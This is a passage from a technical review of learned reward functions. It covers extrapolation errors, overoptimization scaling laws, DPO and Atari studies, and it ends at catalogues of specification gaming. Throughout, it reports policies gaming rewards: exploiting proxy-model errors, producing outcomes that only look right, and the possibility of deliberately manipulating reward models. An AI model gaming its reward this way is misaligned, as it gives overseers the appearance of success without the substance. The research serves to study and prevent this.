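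Tien and colleagues then removed joint angles and velocities from the reward network's input. This helped a great deal in the reaching task but not in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the network needs. Hiding the food from the reward network cut feeding success from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent with the same restricted view still succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the missing information hurt the reward model and not the policy.

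For itch scratching, neither more data nor a larger network nor perfect labels was enough. Performance rose sharply once the network received a ready-made indicator of whether the robot had just scratched properly, which is in effect a hand-written predicate.

Held-out accuracy predicted policy quality poorly throughout. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data. The researchers measured distance from the true reward with EPIC, which ignores scaling and shaping. Rewards fitted to noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those fitted to clean labels on the training states, but further from it on the states that policy training reached. Wulfe and colleagues point out that EPIC also evaluates a learned reward on physically impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, where the reward's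 output is likely to be arbitrary. Their alternative uses a model of the environment to stay close to transitions that can happen.

These experiments used synthetic labels and mostly fixed datasets. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did, would let people rate the spinning arm lower.

### Why low average error does not guarantee low regret

Held-out accuracy weights each state by how often it occurs in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, uses the term *reward-model generalization gap* for the difference between a reward model's quality on its training distribution and its quality on the optimized policy's outputs. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* how badly the optimized policy can perform because of this gap.

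Their setting has finitely many states and actions, a true reward $R$, a learned reward $\hat R$ and a distribution $D$ over state–action pairs that generates the data. The error is the average difference between the two rewards under $D$, as a share of the true reward's range:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|R(s,a)-\hat R(s,a)|}{\max R-\min R}\right]$$

A policy's *regret* is how far its true value falls short of the best achievable, scaled so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. Suppose a policy has regret of at least $L$, and the state–action pairs it ever visits have total probability below $\epsilon$ under $D$. Then, by the theorem, some learned reward with error below $\epsilon$ makes this policy optimal.

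The proof constructs that reward by setting $\hat R$ to the maximum of $R$ on every pair the bad policy visits, and to $R$ everywhere else. The bad policy then earns the maximum at every step, so no policy can score higher. The two rewards differ only on pairs with total probability below $\epsilon$, and by at most the full range of $R$, so the average error is below $\epsilon$. In the table-wiping example, a policy that waves the cloth visits only states with probability 0 in the data, so a learned reward can have an error of exactly 0 and still make that policy optimal.

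Fluri and colleagues also prove that if $D$ gives every state–action pair nonzero probability, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But how low the error must be depends on the rarest pairs. If a pair has probability one in a million, the learned reward can be wrong there by the full range and add only a millionth to the average error.

Sometimes no data distribution is good enough. Suppose there are more than $1/\epsilon$ bad policies, and no two ever take the same action in the same state. Their shares of the data cannot add up to more than 1, so at least one has a share below $\epsilon$, and the construction applies to it. With an error of 0.1%, about a thousand such policies are enough. This may be realistic for language models, which can word a harmful answer in thousands of ways. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalizes the policy for moving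 away from a reference policy.

The error in the theorem is an average over the whole distribution $D$, so a larger sample from $D$ doesn't remove the problem. But the theorem only shows that a bad reward with low error exists. Whether training produces one depends on how networks extrapolate.

### What a network computes far from its data

Many networks consist of *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its output along any straight path eventually becomes a straight line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that this can happen soon after the path leaves the training data. They proved (Theorem 1) that along any direction from the origin, the slope comes within $\epsilon$ of a constant at a distance proportional to $1/\epsilon$. The theorem assumes a two-layer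 network trained with squared loss in the *neural tangent kernel regime*, an idealization in which the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitesimal steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines explained over 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training data.

If the learned reward rises with speed at the edge of the data, it keeps rising linearly beyond it, and the best policy under that reward is to move as fast as the motors allow. The spinning arm's behavior is consistent with this. Its reward network used leaky ReLUs, a variant that is also piecewise linear, and the learned reward had only a slight positive slope in speed.

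By the second theorem, if the true function is linear and the training data cover every direction from the origin, the same kind of network converges to the true function everywhere as the data grow. In the example of crumbs and strokes, the true function is linear, but the data don't cover every direction because they all lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$. Xu and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations can hurt extrapolation in the same way, because some combinations of features are missing from the training data, as when every camel in a set of photographs stands in a desert.

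The feeding robot's problem probably did not come from the shape of the function it had to learn. Absolute distance along one axis is a straight line on each side of zero, and Xu and colleagues' networks could extrapolate such functions with suitable settings. More training runs with the spoon behind the head might therefore have fixed the reward.

In a network of tanh units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, the prediction instead levels off towards a constant as the input moves further in any direction. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found another kind of levelling off, which also occurs in networks with ReLUs. They tested image and text models on eight datasets with shifts such as blurred photographs, sketches in place of photographs, and reviews by new users. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions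 usually moved towards the *optimal constant solution*, the single prediction that would minimise the training loss if it were used for every input. With squared loss, this is the average training label.

They traced this to the size of the signals inside the network. Training aligns each layer's weights with a small set of directions along which familiar inputs lie. Unfamiliar inputs align less well with those directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output comes mostly from the bias terms, which are constants added at each layer. Together, these came close to the optimal constant solution.

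The two results are compatible. Xu and colleagues moved further and further along a direction, so the input grew. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the kind of input while its size stayed roughly the same. A ReLU network without bias terms can show both behaviours, since doubling any input doubles its output, but an unfamiliar input of ordinary size may produce an output close to zero. A reward model that takes joint speeds as input seems more likely to show the first behaviour, and one that takes photographs or text seems more likely to show the second.

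An agent can become more cautious when its reward model's predictions revert to a constant. In one test, an agent earned 1 for labelling an image correctly, −4 for a wrong label and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, a random guess has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As the researchers added noise to the images, the predicted reward of every label moved towards −3.5, and the agent abstained more often. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data.

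If a reward model predicts the training average for unfamiliar states, an agent trained against it has no reason to seek those states when it already earns more than the average, but it does when it earns less. Reward models fitted to comparisons also lack a natural average to return to, since any constant reward predicts even odds for every pair. Kang and colleagues did not test the loss used to fit rewards to comparisons.

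More seriously, the researchers found that the pattern failed for adversarial images, which an optimizer had altered to mislead a digit classifier. Those images produced larger internal signals than normal, and the predictions moved away from the constant. Policy training is a similar search, so the average behaviour on blurred photographs is a poor guide to where it will end. The pattern also failed without an optimizer when a network that estimated age from faces gave higher ages as the researchers added speckled noise, perhaps because it used uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

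For language models, the default depends on a narrower set of examples, the unfamiliar ones in the fine-tuning data. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to output 1 for a correct answer to a factual question and 0 for a wrong one. They called a question unfamiliar when the original model did badly on it. They trained one model on a dataset where every answer to an unfamiliar question was correct, and another on a dataset where all of those answers were wrong. In both datasets, half the answers to familiar questions were correct. As new questions became less familiar, the first model's outputs approached 1 and the second's approached 0.

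A policy trained against the first model could raise its score by making obscure claims not covered by that model's training data. Consistent with this, Kang and colleagues found that overestimated rewards did more harm than underestimated ones when they trained models to write biographies and plot summaries. Reward models designed to avoid overestimates on unfamiliar inputs made the generated text more factual.

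### Probing and reusing learned rewards

Researchers had been looking for such errors in small simulated tasks for some years. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used an 11-by-11-pixel grid in which an agent had to reach a goal block in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 for covering the goal and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a network directly on this reward, using the images before and after each of an expert's moves. This is an easier task than learning from human judgements.

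They measured how much each pixel affected the output and found that the network mostly ignored the first image. They guessed that it had learned to output 1 when no goal was visible, because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. They tested this guess on handmade transitions. The network output about 1 instead of 0 when there was no goal anywhere, and about 0 instead of 1 when there were two goals and the agent had just reached one of them. With many goals, it output a large negative number.

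Yet when Michaud and colleagues trained a policy with this reward in a world with two goals, it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Reaching a goal still scored about 0 and everything else scored slightly less, so the ranking was right even though the values were wrong. They note that this was luck. If the world had contained an object that removed all the goals, the learned reward would have led the agent straight to it.

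They found a similar result in two Atari games. In Seaquest, the learned reward depended mainly on the score display, which changes as soon as a point is scored. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to help, and the network attended to the ball. Removing the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier. But without the display, a policy trained on this noisy reward still scored 540 points, 58% of the 934 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. With the display, the scores were 712 and 1,746, or 41%. A shift can therefore change a reward model's outputs a lot without making the policy correspondingly worse.

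In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a learned reward model could train a policy other than the one it had trained alongside. They froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from random starting weights. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparison, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, while the number of comparisons stayed the same. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five new policies per model.

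Longer training improved the original policies but made the new ones worse. Clips from an 8-million-step run mostly showed good running, while clips from a 1-million-step run also showed poor running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model from the longer run overfitted to good running and guided untrained policies poorly. HalfCheetah's true reward is essentially linear, so Xu and colleagues' second theorem suggests that a network could extrapolate it from sufficiently varied data.

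A second experiment used a small grid of two rooms, where the agent should stay in the inner one. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, and some reward networks gave a few of its squares higher rewards than any square in the inner room. New policies sometimes went there and earned almost nothing. Each square had its own input to the network, so training never adjusted the input weights of an unvisited square, and the square's reward depended partly on the random starting values of those weights. Averaging five networks fixed this, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original one. If the five errors are independent, averaging cuts their typical size by more than half. The length of the original policy's training made no significant difference in this environment, so McKinney and colleagues' first result may not be general.

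Language reward models can also agree on familiar data and disagree elsewhere. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each into five reward models. For each task and model size, the accuracies of the 25 reward models had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But two reward models built on different pretrained models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries or chat responses was best. Their rankings diverged further as a policy was trained against one of them.

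Reward models built from the same base model agreed more with each other, even about outputs that reward models built from other bases scored much lower. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that ten reward models on one shared base still gave different scores to identical responses, though harmless constant offsets between the models could explain some of the differences. Disagreement at least warns of a possible error, but averaging doesn't remove an error that every model shares, and Eisenstein and colleagues found several such cases.

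A network's design affects how fast it degrades as the data shifts. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) studied *value models*, which predict the reward a language model will eventually earn but do not supply it. On familiar data, a value model that generates its estimate as text was slightly more accurate than one that outputs a number directly. Its advantage grew with the shift, and its error was more than 50% lower on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition.

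### Adding information that the data lack

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to supply the missing distinctions. In its standard example, a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The demonstrations fit "pack paintbrushes" as well as "pack art supplies", and the reward is in practice undefined for modelling clay. GIFT gives a language model the demonstrations, along with examples of behaviour the person did not prefer, and prompts it to identify the intention that separates them. When the robot meets a new object, the language model classifies the object as relevant or irrelevant to that intention. The robot treats a relevant object as the corresponding training object, so clay scores as a paintbrush would, and treats an irrelevant one as a distractor. In the notation $r = f(O(s))$, the method changes $O$ but not $f$.

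Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tabletop tasks with over 50 objects, measuring how often the reward picked the trajectory the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next-best way of matching objects by 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% on placing a mug and sweeping up a spill. Matching by appearance wrongly paired a paintbrush with a broomstick, and matching by name wrongly paired it with a toothbrush. The method needs symbolic descriptions of the objects, and it does not yet abstain when the language model infers the intention with low confidence.

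The reward in these tests was a weighted sum of measured features, not a neural network. It was symbolic in form, with weights learned from data, and the problem of paintbrushes and clay still arose. Fitting any reward to narrow data therefore risks picking up spurious features, whereas the extrapolation results of Xu and Kang concern neural networks specifically.

Another approach looks for features that keep their meaning across several sources of data. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, start from experts who do the same task in different styles. Pooling their demonstrations lets the reward model mistake the most common style for the goal. The authors instead keep each expert $e$ separate and minimize

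$$\sum_e \left( \mathcal{L}_e(\varphi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_w \mathcal{L}_e(w \cdot \varphi)\big|_{w=1} \right\|^2 \right)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the learned representation, $\mathcal{L}_e$ is the loss on expert $e$'s demonstrations, and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1. The second term is large when rescaling the representation would improve the fit to one expert, so it discourages features whose relation to good behaviour varies between experts. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

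Ovinnikov and colleagues learned rewards for five simulated walking and running robots from ten demonstrations each, then trained new policies on robots with altered body masses. The penalty improved true performance over a wide range of alterations for three of the robots and did not reduce it for the other two. They chose $\lambda$ separately for each robot from the values that performed best, which would be hard to do without a true reward to measure performance.

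The penalty also helps only if the experts differ in a way that distinguishes the possible rewards. If every expert at the kitchen table removes one gram per stroke, every split of weight between crumbs and strokes fits all the experts perfectly, so the penalty is zero for every split.

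## What optimization against a learned reward does to true performance

The errors described so far do no harm until a policy reaches the states where they occur. Researchers had often seen true performance fall while reward-model scores kept rising, but human judgements were too expensive for careful measurement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided that cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges. Its models belong to the GPT-3 generation, but later studies still start from its curves.

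### A large model plays the human

Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which an earlier project had trained on human comparisons, and treated its score as the true reward, calling it the *gold* reward. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters answered a broad range of instructions, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of these answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized the language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which they could measure as often as they liked because it required no human raters.

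The experiments optimized the proxy score in two ways. *Best-of-n* selection draws n answers from the language model, keeps the one with the highest proxy score and leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, here without an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

One of their examples is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? The proxy had 12 million parameters.

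| n | Gist of the answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The selected answer was right with ten samples but wrong with a hundred. The gold score fluctuates on a single question like this one. The smooth curves in Gao et al. appear only after averaging over many questions.

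They measured how far optimization had gone by the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the starting policy. This is the average, over the answers that the optimized policy gives, of the logarithm of the factor by which optimization has raised each answer's probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

Best-of-n has a simple formula for this. Let $u$ be the probability that a random answer scores no higher than the chosen one. For a single random answer, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, $u$ has density $n u^{n-1}$, which is also the factor by which selection has raised the probability of that answer. Under this density the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, so

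$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The derivation assumes that the same answer never comes up twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula is only an upper bound. If a model answers yes or no with even odds, selection can at most make the better answer certain, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. This error is negligible for most paragraphs of text, but maybe not for an answer as short as "A sponge".

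### The two fitted curves

A small change to a policy raises the KL divergence by roughly the square of its size, so Gao and colleagues worked with the square root, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. They set the starting policy's average gold score to 0 and found that the following curves fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

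The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values for each method and each proxy. Suppose that for best-of-n $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, reaches zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta = 1$. (One of the paper's captions gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
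|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

With these coefficients, the first ten samples in best-of-n bring most of the gain. Going from 147 samples to 1,000 loses a twentieth of it, and losing all of it takes about 24 million samples per question. Best-of-n can therefore overoptimize, but large losses require a great deal of computing.

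For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero $e \approx 2.7$ times as far out. The best-of-n curve returns to zero twice as far out as its peak. The reinforcement-learning curve has infinite slope at $d = 0$, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds near that point. The alternatives they tried with a finite slope there either extrapolated worse or needed another coefficient.

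*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* chose its best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the results well when the experiment was extended to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. This is better evidence than a good fit after the fact, since many formulas can fit a curve that rises and then falls. The paper found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score.

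Random error in the proxy can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it falls. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then has an expected true reward 1 point above average. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but a higher proxy score still predicts a higher true reward, though this may not hold if the noise has heavier tails. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall, and most of the $\beta$ term, to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Their example is a reward model that learned from its data that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

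### What moves the peak

With 90,000 training comparisons, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxies got larger, roughly linearly with the logarithm of their parameter count. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every proxy size, so a larger proxy helped almost entirely by making the decline later and slower.

More data also helped. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Above the threshold, gold scores rose and overoptimization weakened as data increased, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule relating $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the amount of data.

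The gold scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same. The larger policy gained less from optimization because its answers were better to begin with. These results are mildly reassuring, since a more capable policy might be expected to find a proxy's errors sooner, but the comparison covers only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

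KL divergence is less useful for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement, and it also took longer to overoptimize. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the divergence without changing either score.

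Adding a KL penalty to the reward did not raise the gold score that policies reached at a given divergence. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence, which has the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues saw signs that this result depends on the training settings. If it holds more widely, setting the penalty's strength is equivalent to choosing when to stop, and still requires knowing where the gold score peaks.

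### How much optimization the data can support

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) reports that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. Here $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, meaning how far the policy may move from its starting point.

Their theory uses a deliberately simple world. There are many possible answers, each with an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of them relevant, and the policy must choose one of those. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards. For any policy that learns from the comparisons, the average gain over the starting policy satisfies

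$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit set by $K$ comes from a standard inequality about how much an average can change when a distribution moves by $K$ nats. Here it caps the gain at $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every $t > 0$. The cap is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This matches the first part of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, where the gain rises in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$.

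The number of comparisons, $M$, limits how much a policy can gain because the comparisons include at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data don't distinguish between answers that nobody compared, so choosing one of those gives an average reward. A policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of about $2pM$ answers, and the best of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

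Aouad and colleagues also show that the bound is close to achievable. Comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers uses up the $M$ comparisons and ranks those answers completely. The highest-ranked relevant answer is then the best of about $p\sqrt{2M}$ relevant answers. The square root halves the logarithm of $M$, so for large budgets this falls short of the bound by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$. The same construction works with noisy labels once there are enough comparisons.

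Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the cap on the gain only slowly. If $p$ is 1%, the cap is 3.9 standard deviations with 100,000 comparisons and 4.45 with a million, so ten times the data raises it by 14%.

Setting the two limits equal gives the stopping rule, in which $K$ grows like $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some available improvement unused, while a larger one risks exploiting errors when the data offer nothing more to gain. For best-of-n, where $K$ is about $\log n - 1$, n should therefore grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. In the example, n is about 5,400 for 100,000 comparisons and 54,000 for a million. These figures depend on $p$, which nobody knows for a real language model, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a stopping point that already works than for finding one from scratch.

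The bound also levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. In the construction that comes close to the bound, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. The examples of crumbs and strokes showed why a fitted network is not the best possible estimate. The theory indicates where further optimization stops improving the true reward, but not how much continuing would reduce it.

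Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's design with newer and larger models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold standard in place of a human, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 user prompts, paired the answers, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-n selection to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

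For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$, so the peak clearly rises much more slowly than the amount of data. But a line in $\log M$ accounted for 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the smallest proxy had noisy labels. The two fits are so close because $\log M$ only ran from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range $\sqrt{\log M}$ is almost a linear function of $\log M$. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better than $\log M$ by a statistically significant margin.

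These fits test how high the peak is but not whether it occurs at the predicted $K$, so they support the stopping rule only indirectly. The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so part of the benefit may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. They got similar results when they reweighted the sampled answers to imitate ideal KL-penalized training, but they did not train a policy.

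### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Since overoptimization seems to come from querying a reward model about unfamiliar answers, training without a reward model might avoid it. *Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, is the best-known method of this kind. In ordinary training with a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the ideal policy makes each answer $y$ more likely by a factor proportional to $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$. Solving for the reward gives

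$$r(y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy directly to people's comparisons. The policy then contains an implicit reward, and no separate network computes one.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in performance. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged whether the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. As the penalty weakened and the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. Runs with weak penalties peaked after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The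 smallest models began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest models trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of their best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The results therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't show which formula is right.

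Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to comparisons that leave much of the policy undetermined. For example, a starting policy might give three answers, A, B and C, equal probability. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C with either. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, and it is lowest when they are equal. A policy that gives A and B 50% each minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives them 1% each and C 98%, whether C is a good summary or nonsense. When the researchers trained a small network on a single comparison between two action sequences, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

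This resembles the undetermined split between crumbs and strokes, except that here the gap in the data affects the policy directly. Removing the reward model does not supply the missing information. It also doesn't make accuracy on comparisons, the usual test, more informative. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy was almost unrelated to the win rate, much as Tien and colleagues found for robots.

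Answer length is one feature these models exploited, and smaller models relied on it more. Penalizing length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't prevent overoptimization, so length can't be the whole explanation.

A KL divergence that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested an objective that rewards varied outputs and has no penalty for leaving the starting policy. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without immediate collapse. A model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimized severely at similar KL values. This result is a reason not to rely on different policies peaking at nearly the same divergence, as Gao's two did.

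### A frozen reward model in Atari games

In video games, the score can serve as the true objective, so researchers can measure performance without a model standing in for a human. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games using recorded human play and up to 6,800 comparisons between short clips. In most runs, a program labelled the clips according to the game score. The researchers blacked out the score display so that the reward model could not read it.

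They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, even though the reward model was already good when training began, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the agent found behaviour that the frozen model overrated, so the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score fell steeply.

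When the reward model kept learning alongside the agent, the researchers saw only temporary drops of this kind, because new comparisons corrected the reward once the bad behaviour became common. McKinney and colleagues later found a related weakness in frozen reward models for simulated robots. Leike and colleagues reprinted the Atari result as an example of reward gaming. They wrote that uncertainty about whether better reward models can prevent such gaming in practice may be the greatest weakness of their approach.

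The Atari curves look more abrupt than Gao's, perhaps because each shows one run of one game instead of an average over many prompts. The agents also started from scratch and had 50 million steps to find a loophole, so they could end up very far from the play the reward model had learned from.

### What a gold model leaves out

In the riddle about holes and water, the gold model gave the pothole 0.55 and the sponge 0.48. Moving from the sponge to the pothole therefore counts as an improvement in the experiment, but most people would call it a mistake. The gold model is also a learned reward and has its own errors. A curve of gold scores shows how far the proxy departs from the gold model, so a policy could exploit errors the two share without the curve showing it. Shared errors are quite likely in Gao's experiment, since both models came from the GPT-3 family. Aouad and colleagues used different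 families for their gold model and their proxies, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out the difference between what people choose and what they want. People sometimes prefer an outcome that only looks right, such as a robot hand that appears to grasp a ball. A policy that learned to produce such outcomes would raise both human ratings and the reward-model score.

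Human labels also differ from synthetic ones in systematic ways. Aouad and colleagues simulated noisy preferences by sampling labels with probabilities based on the difference in gold reward, which reversed about a third of them. Errors like these average out with enough data. The human raters used by Ibarz and colleagues had consistent biases. They favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring a promising path, and the resulting rewards trapped agents in repetitive, useless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked the agent down for dying, although death does not reduce the score. Agents trained on human labels did clearly worse than those trained on synthetic labels in three of the nine games and better in only one.

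*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) observes that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimization used synthetic settings, because human evaluation is expensive and can't supply a numerical score during training. It suggests comparing answers from different stages of training and converting the win rates into Elo scores. These scores can be plotted over the course of training without a gold model, though a person or model still has to judge each comparison.

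Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used real human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. Several people had rated each text, so the researchers could treat one person's ratings as the proxy and the average of the others as the true objective. They then shifted weight gradually towards texts with high proxy scores. For small shifts, they proved that the human-rated gain is approximately

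$$A\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} + B\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The coefficient $A$ reflects how well the proxy correlates with human ratings, and $B$ describes how the gain begins to bend as the weight concentrates on high-scoring texts. When $B$ is negative, the gain curve has the same shape as Gao's best-of-n curve, with $\alpha = A$ and $\beta = -B$. Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from 30% of the texts and used them to predict the gains on the other 70%. These predictions were more accurate than those from $A$ alone, so the bend is measurable in human data.

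However, they tested the formula only up to a KL divergence of 0.1 nats. Even choosing the better of two answers corresponds to 0.19 nats by the best-of-n formula, and the peak in the worked example was at 4 nats. They also caution that a negative $B$ indicates slowing gains, not an eventual decline.

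## What the catalogues of specification gaming show about each kind

Gao's and Choi's experiments each measured one kind of objective under controlled conditions. Researchers have also catalogued failures from wherever they occurred. These catalogues include both programs and networks, so they seem useful for comparing the two.

### Three overlapping collections

The oldest of the three main collections comes from digital evolution, where a computer repeatedly copies, mutates and selects candidate designs. In engineering uses, a *fitness function* scores each candidate, much as a reward does in reinforcement learning. Lehman, Clune and colleagues compiled *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) by asking for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists. They chose 32 of the 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection and made the people who sent them co-authors. Only two of the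 paper's four categories concern things going wrong, one for badly specified fitness functions and one for bugs that evolution exploited. The other two cover results that exceeded expectations and results that resembled biology.

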